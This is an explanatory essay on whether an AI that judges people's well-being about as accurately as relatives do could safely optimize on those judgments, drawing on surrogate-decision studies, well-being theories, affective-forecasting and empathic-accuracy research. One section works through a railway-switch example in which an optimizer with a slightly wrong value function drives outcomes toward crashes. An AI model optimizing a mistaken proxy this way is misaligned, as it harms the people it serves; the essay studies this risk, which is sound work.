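# Is human-level accuracy in judging others' well-being enough for safe optimization?

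## What would "human-level" and "safe" mean here?

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a person's life goes for that person. People constantly judge one another's well-being, as when parents choose a school or doctors recommend an operation. They do this better than chance and well enough for ordinary life, but they still make many mistakes. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, ask whether judgments this accurate would be good enough for a system that acted on them with far more power than any person has.

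Suppose a man is unconscious after a stroke and left no instructions. His daughter must choose between a treatment that is more likely to keep him alive and one that is more likely to keep him comfortable. In many parts of the world, she must choose the one he would choose if he could, even if she prefers the other or thinks it is better. This is the principle of substituted judgment, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* sets out.

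When a surrogate decides for a patient who cannot, nobody can check whether she has correctly judged what he would want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. The patient may have left no record of his wishes, and he cannot state them now. He may die without ever stating them, or recover after the illness has changed his mind. Researchers therefore test surrogates on hypothetical cases. People who can still decide for themselves say what they would want in a carefully described situation, and their relatives predict the answer. The relatives are right about 68% of the time.

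The daughter's mistakes have limited effects because she chooses once, for one man, between two treatments that his doctors already consider reasonable. A system with equally good judgment could search millions of options that no doctor has reviewed (drug combinations, schedules, care homes, ways of presenting the choice to the family) and carry out whichever scores highest. Some options would score high because they are good for the father, and others because the system misjudges them. A longer list would contain more of both kinds.

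Alignment researchers study a general version of this problem, called value learning, in which an AI that serves people has to learn what is good for them from limited evidence. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes it with two functions. A person's values assign a worth V to every outcome the person cares about. The AI builds its own version, V′, from the part of V the person communicates, and must then extend V′ to outcomes nobody told it about, including some the person has never considered. It may reach human-level accuracy, meaning that its judgments agree with the person's own report or choice as well as those of a partner, relative or close friend do. One AI prototype that Earp and colleagues cite predicted treatment preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, which is within the range for relatives.

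What the AI does with V′ is a separate question. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes systems that learn by maximizing a reward as very powerful optimizers, and raises the long-term concern that such a system might optimize for something people did not really want. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, draw a comparison with medical school, where students sit exams before they treat patients. An AI would likewise have to pass some test of its values before anyone deployed it, and human-level accuracy is a proposed pass mark. It is disputed whether getting human values slightly wrong would end badly, and Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the wider argument for catastrophe.

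### Three accounts of well-being

Testing the accuracy of judgments about well-being requires correct answers to compare them against, but philosophers disagree about what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their theories into three families.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. On this view, the natural measure of well-being is how people say they feel. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they lay plugged in and wrote nothing. Many people think plugging in would be a mistake, even judged only by the user's own interests.

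Desire theorists say that people are better off when they get what they want. Economists adopted this view partly because pleasure and pain are private and hard to compare, whereas choices can be observed and reveal preferences. But people can want odd things. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a very strong desire for more of it every morning, and that is free and always available. If satisfying more desires always made a life better, people would be better off addicted to this drug. Some theorists count only the desires a person would have when fully informed. A counterexample from John Rawls is a brilliant mathematician who knows all the options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns.

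The third family holds that some things, typically including friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics call this elitist. One reply is a hybrid view, in which these goods benefit only people who enjoy or want them. The matching measure would be an outside record of a person's health, learning or friendships, perhaps with weights chosen by someone else.

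The experience machine and Parfit's drug are extreme options that each score highest on one measure of well-being, but most people would refuse them. They hardly matter in ordinary life, since the machine isn't available. But a system that searched hard for high scores on the same measure would be looking for options like these.

Official statistics draw on more than one of these accounts. In its guidelines on measuring subjective well-being, the OECD (2025) separates life evaluation (how satisfied people are on reflection), affect (what they feel) and eudaimonia (a sense of worth, meaning and purpose), and treats all three as a complement to objective measures. The OECD reports that close to 90% of its member states now collect data on life satisfaction, while practice on affect and eudaimonia still varies.

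In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave survey respondents pairs of options and asked which they would choose and which would give them higher well-being. One pair compared an $80,000 job with reasonable hours and about 7.5 hours of sleep a night to a $140,000 job with unusual hours. The two answers usually matched, but they also differed in systematic ways, and expected effects on purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped to explain people's choices. So a judge could predict a person's choices very well but their happiness somewhat less well. The daughter deciding for her father faces the same split. Under substituted judgment, she follows the choice he would make. Under the "best interests" standard, as described in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated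 Patients?*, she picks whatever best promotes his overall well-being.

Studies of how accurately people judge one another check those judgments almost entirely against the judged person's self-reports and choices. Someone who believes in objective goods can fairly object that this measures the wrong thing.

### Measuring accuracy

Some studies report accuracy as a correlation and others as a percentage of matches. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly in step). It doesn't measure whether the scores are at the same level. If a wife rates her husband's mood exactly two points too low every evening, her ratings correlate perfectly with his but never match them.

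Psychologists who study couples separate accuracy from bias in how partners judge each other's feelings. In *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication*, Steinebach, Stein and Schnell (2025) had 51 couples rate their own and each other's feelings while they texted. Their framework distinguishes tracking accuracy (whether the ratings rise and fall with the partner's real feelings), mean-level bias (whether the ratings are too high or too low overall) and assumed similarity (whether judges read their own mood into the partner). The couples showed both tracking accuracy and assumed similarity.

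These errors affect decisions differently. A constant error in level doesn't change how treatments rank, so it is harmless when the only task is to pick the best one. It does matter when deciding whether any treatment is worth its burdens, because that decision depends on the level itself. Errors in ranking directly distort the choice among options. Assumed similarity works well when judge and subject are alike, but leads to errors where they differ.

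Correlations and percentages can be put on one scale. For yes/no judgments that split evenly,

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. Wuensch (2015), in the teaching note *CL*, credits the formula to Dunlap (1994) and illustrates it with fathers and sons. Their heights correlate at 0.40, so a man of above-average height has a 63% chance of a son of above-average height. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, spell out the assumptions: both quantities follow a joint bell curve, and the cut falls at the average of each.

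The arcsine comes from geometry. The father's leaning toward or against a treatment has some strength, and so does the daughter's estimate of it. If these are two bell-curve quantities with correlation r, they behave like the shadows that one randomly pointing arrow casts on two lines separated by an angle of arccos(r). The shadows fall on opposite sides of zero only when the arrow points into one of the two wedges between the perpendiculars to those lines, which has probability arccos(r)/π. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula for the chance that the estimate and the leaning point the same way.

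Agreement of 68% thus corresponds to an r of about 0.54, and 61% to about 0.34. Even an r of 0.70 gives only 75% agreement, and 90% requires an r of 0.95. Here, r is the correlation between the underlying leanings. Coding the answers themselves as 0 and 1 and correlating those would give only 0.36 for the same 68% agreement.

The conversion fails when answers are unevenly split. If 80% of patients want a treatment, a surrogate who always says yes scores 80% without knowing anything about any individual patient. Suppose another surrogate's sense of each patient's leaning correlates with the truth at 0.54, and this surrogate says no as often as patients do, one time in five. On the same bell-curve assumptions, this surrogate scores about 78%, slightly worse than the one who always says yes. A percentage therefore means little unless we know what always giving the most common answer would have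 scored.

### Who is better off, and what would help

Judging which of two people is better off is a different skill from judging which of two options would make one person better off, and studies often mix the two. A stranger who learns that one woman is healthy and happily married, and that another is ill and alone, can guess which of them reports the better life. Someone could make such guesses about a thousand people, and the guesses could correlate fairly well with what those people report, without the guesser knowing what would help any of them.

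In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) used data on 4,749 households eligible for a cash-transfer programme in rural Kenya to predict how poor each household would be without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. They then compared the neediest half with the half that stood to gain most. Without the transfer, the neediest half consumed 45% less per person than the half that stood to gain most, but the transfer's effect on consumption was 64% larger in the latter. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that choosing recipients by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive. Consumption is a rough stand-in for well-being, and the study compares gains between households rather than the effects of different options on the same household. Still, it shows that good information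 about who is badly off can be a poor guide to what an action will do.

Patterns across people can even reverse within a person. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* describes how people who respond faster on psychological tests also tend to be more accurate, yet each of them makes more mistakes when hurrying. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* gives an example closer to well-being. Fear and avoidance go together across people, but the link within individuals varied a good deal, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid.

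A system that chooses actions for someone needs to compare options for that person. The couples' tracking accuracy is closer to this than a ranking of strangers, because it follows one partner over time, but someone can notice that her husband feels worse tonight without knowing what would cheer him up. Surrogate studies are closer still because they are about choices, but a relative can score well in them by knowing what most patients want.

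### Optimizers, proxies and three standards of safety

An optimizer is any process that searches among options for the one with the highest score. That score is a proxy when it stands in for the real goal, as a judgment of someone's well-being does here. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes the target.

The easiest optimizer to analyze is best-of-n, which draws n options at random, scores each with the proxy, and takes the top scorer. A larger n means stronger optimization. There is no selection when n = 1, and when n = 100 the winner is, on average, at about the 99th percentile of the proxy's scores. The pool of options matters as much as n, because researchers measure a judge's accuracy on some ordinary range of options, the reference behaviour. An r of 0.54 on that range doesn't guarantee that the judge will be accurate about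 the one option in a million that wins a long search.

Cross and colleagues define optimizers more generally. Let f be the value that humans place on each state of the world and g the value that the agent places on it. When the agent's optimizing power k is 0, each state has the same probability as before the agent acted. As k rises, the average of g never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability lies on states where g is close to its maximum. One such optimizer multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kg), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

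Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Humans value the four settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns), and 0 (both turn and crash). The agent has the first three values exactly right and gives the crash 1.0. If all four settings start out equally likely, the formula gives these results:

| Optimizing power k | Average agent value | Average human value | Chance of a crash |
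|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 70% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 99% |

The agent is right about three states in four, and its proxy score keeps rising even as the trains collide. Two things weaken the example as a warning. First, it shows that such an agent could pass a test of 75% agreement, but not how likely training is to produce one. Second, a correlation test would have caught the agent, because the correlation between the two columns of values is about −0.13, far below human level. But that test is less reassuring in larger worlds. Twenty switches have over a million settings, and badly misjudging a single setting would barely change the correlation.

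"Safe" could mean that acting on the proxy is at least as good as not acting. In the notation above, the average of f after optimization is at least what it was at k = 0. For the father, not acting means whatever the hospital would do by default. A more ambitious standard would require the regret, the gap between the best possible f and the f people actually get, to be small. Or "safe" could mean only that the outcome does not fall below some catastrophic floor. Cross and colleagues use such a floor to define a catastrophic value function, but they require the average of f to end up at or below it for every optimizer and every starting point. An agent's value function can therefore fail to meet their definition even if optimizing it leaves people worse off.

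A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. If it always recommends the hospital's default, it causes no new catastrophe but helps nobody. A system that improves care for 9,999 patients and lets the next one die against his wishes does better on average than not acting, but that patient's daughter probably wouldn't consider it safe.

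## How well do people predict their own feelings?

Each of these standards of safety depends on knowing which outcomes are better for a person, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them. Psychologists call people's predictions of their own future feelings affective forecasts. Errors in these forecasts carry over into judgments about others, because people often judge what would be good for someone else by imagining themselves in that person's place. They also affect the answers against which researchers score those judgments. Surrogate studies score a judgment against what people say they would choose for themselves, and Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) argue in *Immune Neglect* that choices rest largely on forecasts. People marry, divorce or become lawyers because they expect to feel better that way. If the forecast is wrong, a judge who predicts the choice perfectly will repeat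 the mistake.

People get some predictions right, such as that they would enjoy a weekend in Paris more than gallbladder surgery. Gilbert and colleagues suspected that people are worse at predicting how long a feeling will last. Psychologists now use the term impact bias for the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings.

### Breakups, tenure and an election

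Gilbert and colleagues looked for this bias in three field studies at the University of Texas at Austin. In each, some people rated how happy they were "in general" from 1 to 7, and forecasters used the same scale to predict how happy they would be in general some time after an event.

In the best-known of the three studies, 33 assistant professors forecast how happy they would be at various times after getting or failing to get tenure, a permanent post. The researchers compared these forecasts with reports from 67 former assistant professors, 47 who had got tenure and 20 who had not. In another study, students who had never been through a breakup predicted how they would feel two months after one, and students who had recently had one reported how they felt. In the third, the researchers stopped voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and phoned them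 a month after George W. Bush had won.

| Event | Forecast happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup, about 2 months later | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| New relationship, about 6 months later | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| No tenure, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| No tenure, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Tenure, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Own candidate lost, 1 month later | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| Own candidate won, 1 month later | 4.90 | 4.40 |

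The professors expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points over the first five years. The actual gap between those with and without tenure was about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Across the three studies, people overestimated the effects of bad events far more consistently than those of good ones.

The samples were small. Only seven of the professors had failed to get tenure within the previous five years, and only a third of the forecasters approached sent back complete answers. The breakup and tenure studies also compared forecasts from one group with reports from another. Perhaps the students who would suffer most from a breakup stay with their partners, so those who have been through one were hardier to begin with. The election study avoids this problem because the same voters made the forecasts and the later reports,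 but the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57.

### Why forecasts overshoot

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes, and later research has concentrated on two of them. One is focalism, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) define as people's tendency to overestimate how much they will think about an event and underestimate how much everything else will affect their thoughts and feelings. A football fan who imagines his team winning pictures the game but not the work deadlines that will take up most of his attention that week. In *Accuracy and artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) describe an earlier experiment in which students wrote a detailed diary of how they would spend the days after a big match, which reduced their overestimates but did not eliminate them.

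The other cause is immune neglect, named after what Gilbert and colleagues call the psychological immune system. When something painful happens, people reinterpret it. A woman whose fiancé leaves her comes to see that he was never right for her, and she feels better. But this only works if she doesn't notice herself doing it, since an excuse gives little comfort once she recognizes it as one. So people recover without learning how they did it, and leave the process out of their next forecast.

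The election gave some direct evidence of this. Before the vote, people who opposed Bush rated how good a governor he would be at 2.93 out of 7, and expected their rating to stay the same if he won. A month after he won, they rated him 3.60, although he had not yet taken office. Gilbert and colleagues then staged unpleasant events in the laboratory. In one experiment, students received an unflattering personality assessment from either a computer program, which is easy to dismiss, or a team of skilled clinicians, who are harder to dismiss. The laboratory forecasters predicted equally lasting distress whether or not the situation helped people explain the bad event away.

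Misjudging recovery in this way can lead people to rank their options wrongly, because they recover much more from some things than from others and don't foresee the difference.

Long-running surveys show similar errors in forecasts made years ahead. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Stutzer and Odermatt (2017) compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years, made in the first interview after a major life event, with the satisfaction the same people reported five years later. The forecasts were systematically wrong after widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage, at least partly because people had not foreseen how far they would adapt. They made these errors even though they were already in the new situation when they made the forecast. Stutzer and Odermatt did not trace the errors after separation and divorce to unforeseen adaptation.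 In a summary carried by the news service idw, the University of Basel adds that people tend to adapt easily to material goods but less easily to social circumstances.

That could mislead someone choosing between two options. Suppose a woman expects a new car to raise her life satisfaction by 2 points and a move closer to her friends to raise it by 1.5, and both forecasts are right for the first month. If she then gets used to three quarters of the car's effect but only a third of the move's, the lasting gains are 0.5 and 1. She buys the car, so anyone who predicted that was right about her choice, even though the move would have given her the larger lasting gain.

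### The dispute over the question

Levine and colleagues argue that part of the impact bias comes from how researchers ask their questions. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine that an event has happened and to predict how happy they will be in general. Later they ask people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. People who have just imagined the event may take the first question to mean "How will you feel about it?" If so, they are predicting their feelings about the event but later reporting their general happiness.

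To test this, Levine and colleagues surveyed 394 students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. Before it, half predicted how happy they would be in general if Barack Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would be about his winning. Both questions drew almost the same forecasts, about 7.5 out of 9 from Obama's supporters and about 3 from John McCain's. After the election, the wording mattered a great deal. McCain's supporters were about as unhappy about the result as their camp had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier about it than predicted. But both camps' happiness in general was much closer to the middle of the scale than their forecasts. Forecasts correlated at 0.89 with feelings about the result but at only 0.30 with feelings in general.

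The correlation of 0.89 overstates how well these students predicted their own feelings, because it pools supporters of both candidates. If the later ratings were spread out like the forecasts, anyone who knew only which candidate a student supported could have predicted the ratings with a correlation of about 0.7.

In a follow-up, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had understood the question about happiness in general. Depending on how the researchers phrased the alternatives, 75% or 81% said they had taken it to be about the election. In a study of exam grades, the team tried to prevent this misunderstanding by first asking students how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. These students then predicted that their happiness in general after a disappointing grade would average 5.14 out of 9, compared with 4.33 among students who were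 asked only the usual question.

Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. They measured the bias as the gap between forecast and reported feelings, in standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely scores are spread). The gap averaged 0.55. It was 0.80 when researchers had asked people about their feelings in general after a delay, and practically zero when they had asked about feelings toward the event itself immediately afterwards.

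Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out studies that contradicted them, misclassified others, and pooled conditions meant to produce opposite effects. Levine, Lench and colleagues report in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raised the bias for immediate questions about the event from zero to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. They reject the recoding, but point out that even with it the bias is larger for delayed questions about feelings in general.

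They also ran a new experiment to test a disputed point, whether a delay of a few minutes matters. Some participants read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the full article. Their average forecast was 4.92 out of 9. Others read the full article and rated their feelings at 4.33 straight away, 3.41 after a few questions about how well written it was, and 2.93 after a neutral two-minute video. The forecasts were reasonably accurate for the first moment but much too high by the end of the video.

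The two sides still disagree about how well people predict the strength of a feeling at its peak. They agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their mood overall. An event's average effect depends on how strongly someone feels when it comes to mind and on how often it does. Suppose a failure lowers a man's mood by 3 points whenever he thinks of it, and he thinks of it a tenth of the time. On average, it lowers his mood by 0.3 points. If he correctly predicts the 3-point drop but expects to think about the failure half the time, he will predict an average drop of 1.5 points, five times the actual one.

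Levine and colleagues argue that peak feelings are often the better guide to a decision. Some years after a child's death, parents may feel no worse in general than they did before it, but that is no reason for them to take less care to protect their other children. For a choice between two jobs or two treatments, however, most of the effect on well-being comes on ordinary days, when people's feelings are hardest for them to forecast. If a system asked people how happy something would make them, they would probably answer about the moments when they are thinking of it.

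### Getting the level right and getting the order right

The figures in the table above measure errors in level, but a forecast that misses the level can still get the order right. Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data of earlier forecasting studies and found that people tend to get the level wrong but do better on the order. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, Gosling concluded that people are "not as hopeless" as the literature suggests. Still, Levine and colleagues cite an average correlation between forecast and experience of only 0.28 across 16 studies. By the conversion in the previous section, that corresponds to predicting correctly about 59% of the time whether someone will feel better or worse than average, compared with 50% by chance.

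This correlation compares different people, not one person's options. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing one person's options by following the same people over time, though they tested everyday forecasts rather than repeating the tenure or election studies. For a week, 209 adults in Australia rated their feelings on their phones up to nine times a day, and each evening they predicted how they would feel the next day. People whose forecasts of positive feelings averaged 10 points higher than other people's also felt about 8 points better. But when someone predicted a day 10 points better than their own usual, they felt only about 2.6 points better than usual. When forecasts are compared with people's evening ratings of the whole day, the results imply a correlation of over 0.9 across people but only about 0.3 across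 one person's days.

Part of the reason is that people don't know what will happen the next day, so a wrong forecast need not mean poor self-knowledge. In a second study, 69 people, most of them Stanford University students or alumni, named the event they were least looking forward to each morning and predicted how it would make them feel. In the evening they rated how it had made them feel. For negative feelings, the within-person correlation between predictions and ratings works out at nearly 0.5. This fits Levine and colleagues' claim that people are better at predicting feelings about a particular event. However, the participants already knew enough about these events in the morning to dread them, and they rated their feelings from memory.

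In both studies, people mostly made small errors in predicting the level of their feelings. The largest error was for the week ahead, when people expected their negative feelings to average about 40 out of 100, but their ratings in the moment averaged about 24.

### Asking someone who has been there

If imagining an event is a poor way to predict how it will feel, people might do better to ask someone who has experienced it. Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson tested this in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). Female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student, then went on the date. As Hinterthuer describes in *Peers Know You Better Than You Do*, some of the women read a short biography of the man that included his tastes, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him.

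The women who had only the other woman's report made more accurate predictions. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 88 students, who predicted their reactions to an evaluation by their peers. Almost nobody expected this result. Participants and independent judges thought that information about the event would be more useful than another person's reaction to it. Time reports that people still preferred to rely on their own forecasts after seeing how inaccurate those forecasts had been.

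The speed-dating experiment was small, with 25 predictions, and the strangers whose reports it used were fellow students at the same university. Their reports were useful because women at one university tend to like the same men. They would be less useful for predicting where one woman's taste differs from everyone else's. Such reports also exist only for options that someone has already tried, so a system with records of many people's experiences could give this kind of advice about common jobs or treatments, but not about an option it had just invented.

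### Choices and forecasts as yardsticks

Suppose an assistant professor is sure that missing out on tenure would ruin the next five years of her life, and a friend thinks she would soon be fairly happy again. The friend's prediction is wrong when scored against her forecast, but probably right when scored against what the professors in Texas later reported. A judge trained to agree with people's forecasts, or with choices based on them, would learn the same mistake. People make related errors about states such as pain or disability when they are not in them, and a judge could learn those too.

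The loss of accuracy can be large. Suppose a judge's estimates correlate at 0.54 with what people choose (the previous section's derived figure for relatives), and those choices correlate at 0.5 with how well things then go for them. If the judge knows nothing about people's well-being beyond what he knows about their choices, the two correlations multiply, and his estimates correlate with their well-being at only 0.27. A judge who also knew how others had fared after the same choice could predict well-being better, though his estimates might then match people's choices less closely.

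One remedy is to score judges against how people actually feel. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* recommends this to researchers who compare ways of doing good. It suggests that intuitive forecasts may lead people to undervalue the relief of mental illness and chronic pain, since both are hard to imagine and people don't easily get used to them. But reports of feelings also depend on when researchers collect them. In Moeck and colleagues' study, people's forecasts of their negative feelings for the coming week were 16 points higher than their ratings in the moment, but only 8 points higher than what they remembered at the end of the week.

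A mistaken forecast doesn't always lead to a mistaken choice either. The survey of job choices and other dilemmas in the previous section found that people care about purpose, family and control over their lives as well as happiness. The assistant professor may want tenure because it would let her finish a difficult book, even if someone convinced her that in five years she would be about as happy without tenure.

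## How well do people judge how others feel?

People often mispredict their own feelings, and they have less information about other people's. To measure how well people judge others' feelings, researchers ask people how happy or satisfied they are, ask someone who knows each of them the same questions about that person, and check how closely the two sets of answers correlate. In a meta-analysis, Schneider and Schimmack pooled 81 of these correlations from 44 samples with 8,897 people and found an average of 0.42. By the arcsine conversion, an informant this accurate can tell whether someone is happier than average about 64% of the time.

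Informants agreed with people most about their life satisfaction and happiness, less about their pleasant feelings, and least about their unpleasant ones. Agreement was higher when the people being judged were older, when researchers combined the ratings of several informants, and when they asked several questions instead of one.

Romantic partners judge each other's personalities about equally well. Fletcher and Kerr found an average correlation of 0.43 across 28 studies of couples, according to *The Self-esteem Stability Scale (SESS) for Cross-Sectional Direct Assessment of Self-esteem Stability*. Closeness seems to matter more than frequent contact. *An other perspective on personality* (2010), a set of meta-analyses covering 44,178 people, found that people judge someone's personality somewhat more accurately when they see them often, but that large gains require intimacy. This was especially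 true of traits that are hard to observe, such as emotional stability.

These correlations all compare different people, so they don't show whether an informant knows what would help any one of them.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires. If a woman answers the same questions twice in one week, her answers will differ slightly even if nothing in her life has changed. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that is not random noise of this kind. Noise in either set of ratings lowers the correlation between them, and researchers correct for it with this formula:

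true r = observed r / √(reliability of self-ratings × reliability of informants' ratings)

A correlation is the extent to which two sets of scores vary together, divided by how widely each set is spread. Random noise in one set is unrelated to the other set, so it doesn't change how much they vary together, but it widens the spread and so lowers the correlation. With a reliability of 0.7, noise makes the spread 1/√0.7 times as wide, and the correction formula removes that factor for each set. If both reliabilities are 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.42 becomes 0.60. In *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*, a study of how lonely people are, the same correction raised the agreement between people and their partners on one questionnaire from 0.55 to 0.68.

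The corrected figure describes how well the informants' settled opinions match people's settled opinions of themselves. But anyone who acts on the informants' ratings has to use them, noise included, so it makes sense to correct only for noise in the self-reports, which gives 0.42/√0.7, or about 0.50.

Reliability also doesn't reveal mistakes that people make every time they answer. A man who always says he is fine, even when he isn't, will give very reliable answers. Zou, Schimmack and Gere (2013), in *The Validity of Well-Being Measures*, examined how far such self-reports can be trusted. They asked 335 students in Toronto and both parents of each student to rate their own well-being over the past six months and that of the other two family members. When rating a relative, they had to answer from that person's point of view, so a daughter would rate how close her father thinks his life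 is to his ideal.

Zou and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that treats whatever the raters agree on as the person's real well-being. According to this model, self-ratings were no more accurate than a single family member's ratings. On any one measure, such as life satisfaction, only about a third of the variation in one rater's scores reflected real differences between people. When the researchers combined their measures, self-ratings correlated at 0.62, and the average of three informants' ratings at 0.77, with the person's real well-being.

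If this is right, the informants in the meta-analysis were better judges than the figure of 0.42 suggests. Suppose that a person's own ratings and an informant's ratings each correlate at 0.65 with the person's true well-being, and that the two raters make unrelated mistakes. The two sets of ratings will then correlate with each other at 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42. The informant scores lower partly because researchers compare her ratings with self-reports that are just as faulty. By the same reasoning, predictions that matched everyone's self-reports perfectly would still correlate with their well-being at only 0.62.

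This model's weakness is that it treats agreement as truth. If a student hides her unhappiness from both parents, they will agree that she is happy, and the model will partly treat their shared mistake as correct and her honest answer as an error. Zou and colleagues found signs that parents share biases when they rate their children. A little evidence from outside the model suggests that informants notice things self-reports miss. *Participant versus informant reports of changes in social, emotional, and financial functioning*, an exercise study with older adults, found that informants' ratings at the start predicted how satisfied the participants later said they were. The participants' own ratings at the start were no better at predicting this, and if anything, higher ratings went with slightly lower satisfaction later.

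### Judging feelings from moment to moment

A husband may know that his wife is generally content but have no idea what is upsetting her at dinner. The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a way to measure how well people judge what someone is thinking or feeling at a particular moment, which they call empathic accuracy. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* (Schroeder, Husman and Hodges, 2025) describes the procedure. Two people talk while a camera records them. One of them then watches the recording and writes down what she was thinking or feeling at certain moments. The other watches the same recording, which stops at those moments, and writes down what he thinks she was thinking or feeling.

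Independent raters compare each guess with what she wrote. *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* (Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues, 2016) uses a version in which a guess earns 2 points if it has essentially the same content, 1 if the content is similar, and 0 if it is different. The score is the percentage of possible points. Over ten moments, someone who earned 2 points for each of two guesses and 0 for the other eight would have 4 of 20 possible points, or 20%.

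In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes said that strangers score about 20% on average and close friends about 30%. Married couples do about as well as friends or slightly better. People who have only stereotypes and a general sense of the conversation score about 5%, and hardly anyone scores above 60%. These scores aren't directly comparable to the 68% for relatives predicting treatment choices, because a relative only has to pick one of two answers, whereas Ickes's participants have to work out another person's thought from scratch.

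*Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes an experiment by Stinson and Ickes with male friends and strangers. The friends judged each other more accurately because they knew about each other's lives from earlier conversations. Stinson and Ickes ruled out two other explanations, that friends talk more openly and that they resemble each other. In *Mind-Reading Accuracy in Intimate Relationships*, Thomas and Fletcher (2003) had partners, friends and strangers judge the members of 50 dating couples. The partners were more accurate than the friends, who were more accurate than the strangers.

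Long relationships don't guarantee high scores, though. Hinnekens and colleagues recorded 155 Belgian couples, together for 12 years on average, arguing about a problem in their relationship. Men and women scored between 19% and 22% for both thoughts and feelings, about the same as Ickes's strangers. The recordings stopped every 90 seconds, whether or not anyone remembered a distinct thought, which may have made the task harder. The couples may also have had reasons to avoid learning what their partners thought, since Hinnekens and colleagues cite evidence that partners become less accurate when knowing each other's thoughts would threaten the relationship.

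What someone says is the best clue to what they are thinking. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) reviews experiments in which people who only heard a conversation did about as well as people who also saw it. People who read a transcript did worse than either group, but better than those who watched the video without hearing the words. Stereotypes can help too. Hodges and Kezer asked 326 White American students to guess the thoughts of Middle Eastern men in recorded interviews. Students who relied on stereotypes did better, not worse as the researchers had expected, perhaps because their stereotypes were less negative than the researchers had assumed. A judge can therefore score above chance partly by knowing what people in a certain group tend to think.

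People also tend to overestimate how well they know each other. The psychologist Nicholas Epley gave married couples 20 statements of opinion, such as whether their family was too heavily in debt, and asked them to predict their spouse's answers on a seven-point scale. According to The World (2015), they got 4.9 right on average, compared with 2.8 for random guessing. Matching an answer exactly is a strict test, but Epley concluded that "confidence tends to outstrip accuracy" even with the people we know best.

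### Hot and cold states

People find it especially hard to judge feelings they aren't having. The economist George Loewenstein distinguishes "hot" states, such as pain, hunger, fear or craving, from "cold" states, in which a person is calm and comfortable. An empathy gap is the failure to correctly imagine a state one isn't in. Someone in a cold state underestimates how much a hot state would change what she wants and does. Someone in a hot state also misjudges what he would want in a cold one, as when a hungry man thinks he would still want a large slice of cake after a big meal.

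*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which women a month away from giving birth preferred to avoid anaesthesia, as did women in early labour. As the pain increased, their preferences shifted strongly towards having it. The shift shows that the women had not foreseen how they would feel, but it doesn't show which preference was better for them. A husband who correctly judged what his wife wanted a month before the birth could be wrong about what she wanted during labour.

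Van Boven and colleagues argue that the same gaps distort judgments of others because people judge others in two steps. People first imagine how they would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for how that person differs from them. If they misjudge their own reaction, the adjustment starts from the wrong place.

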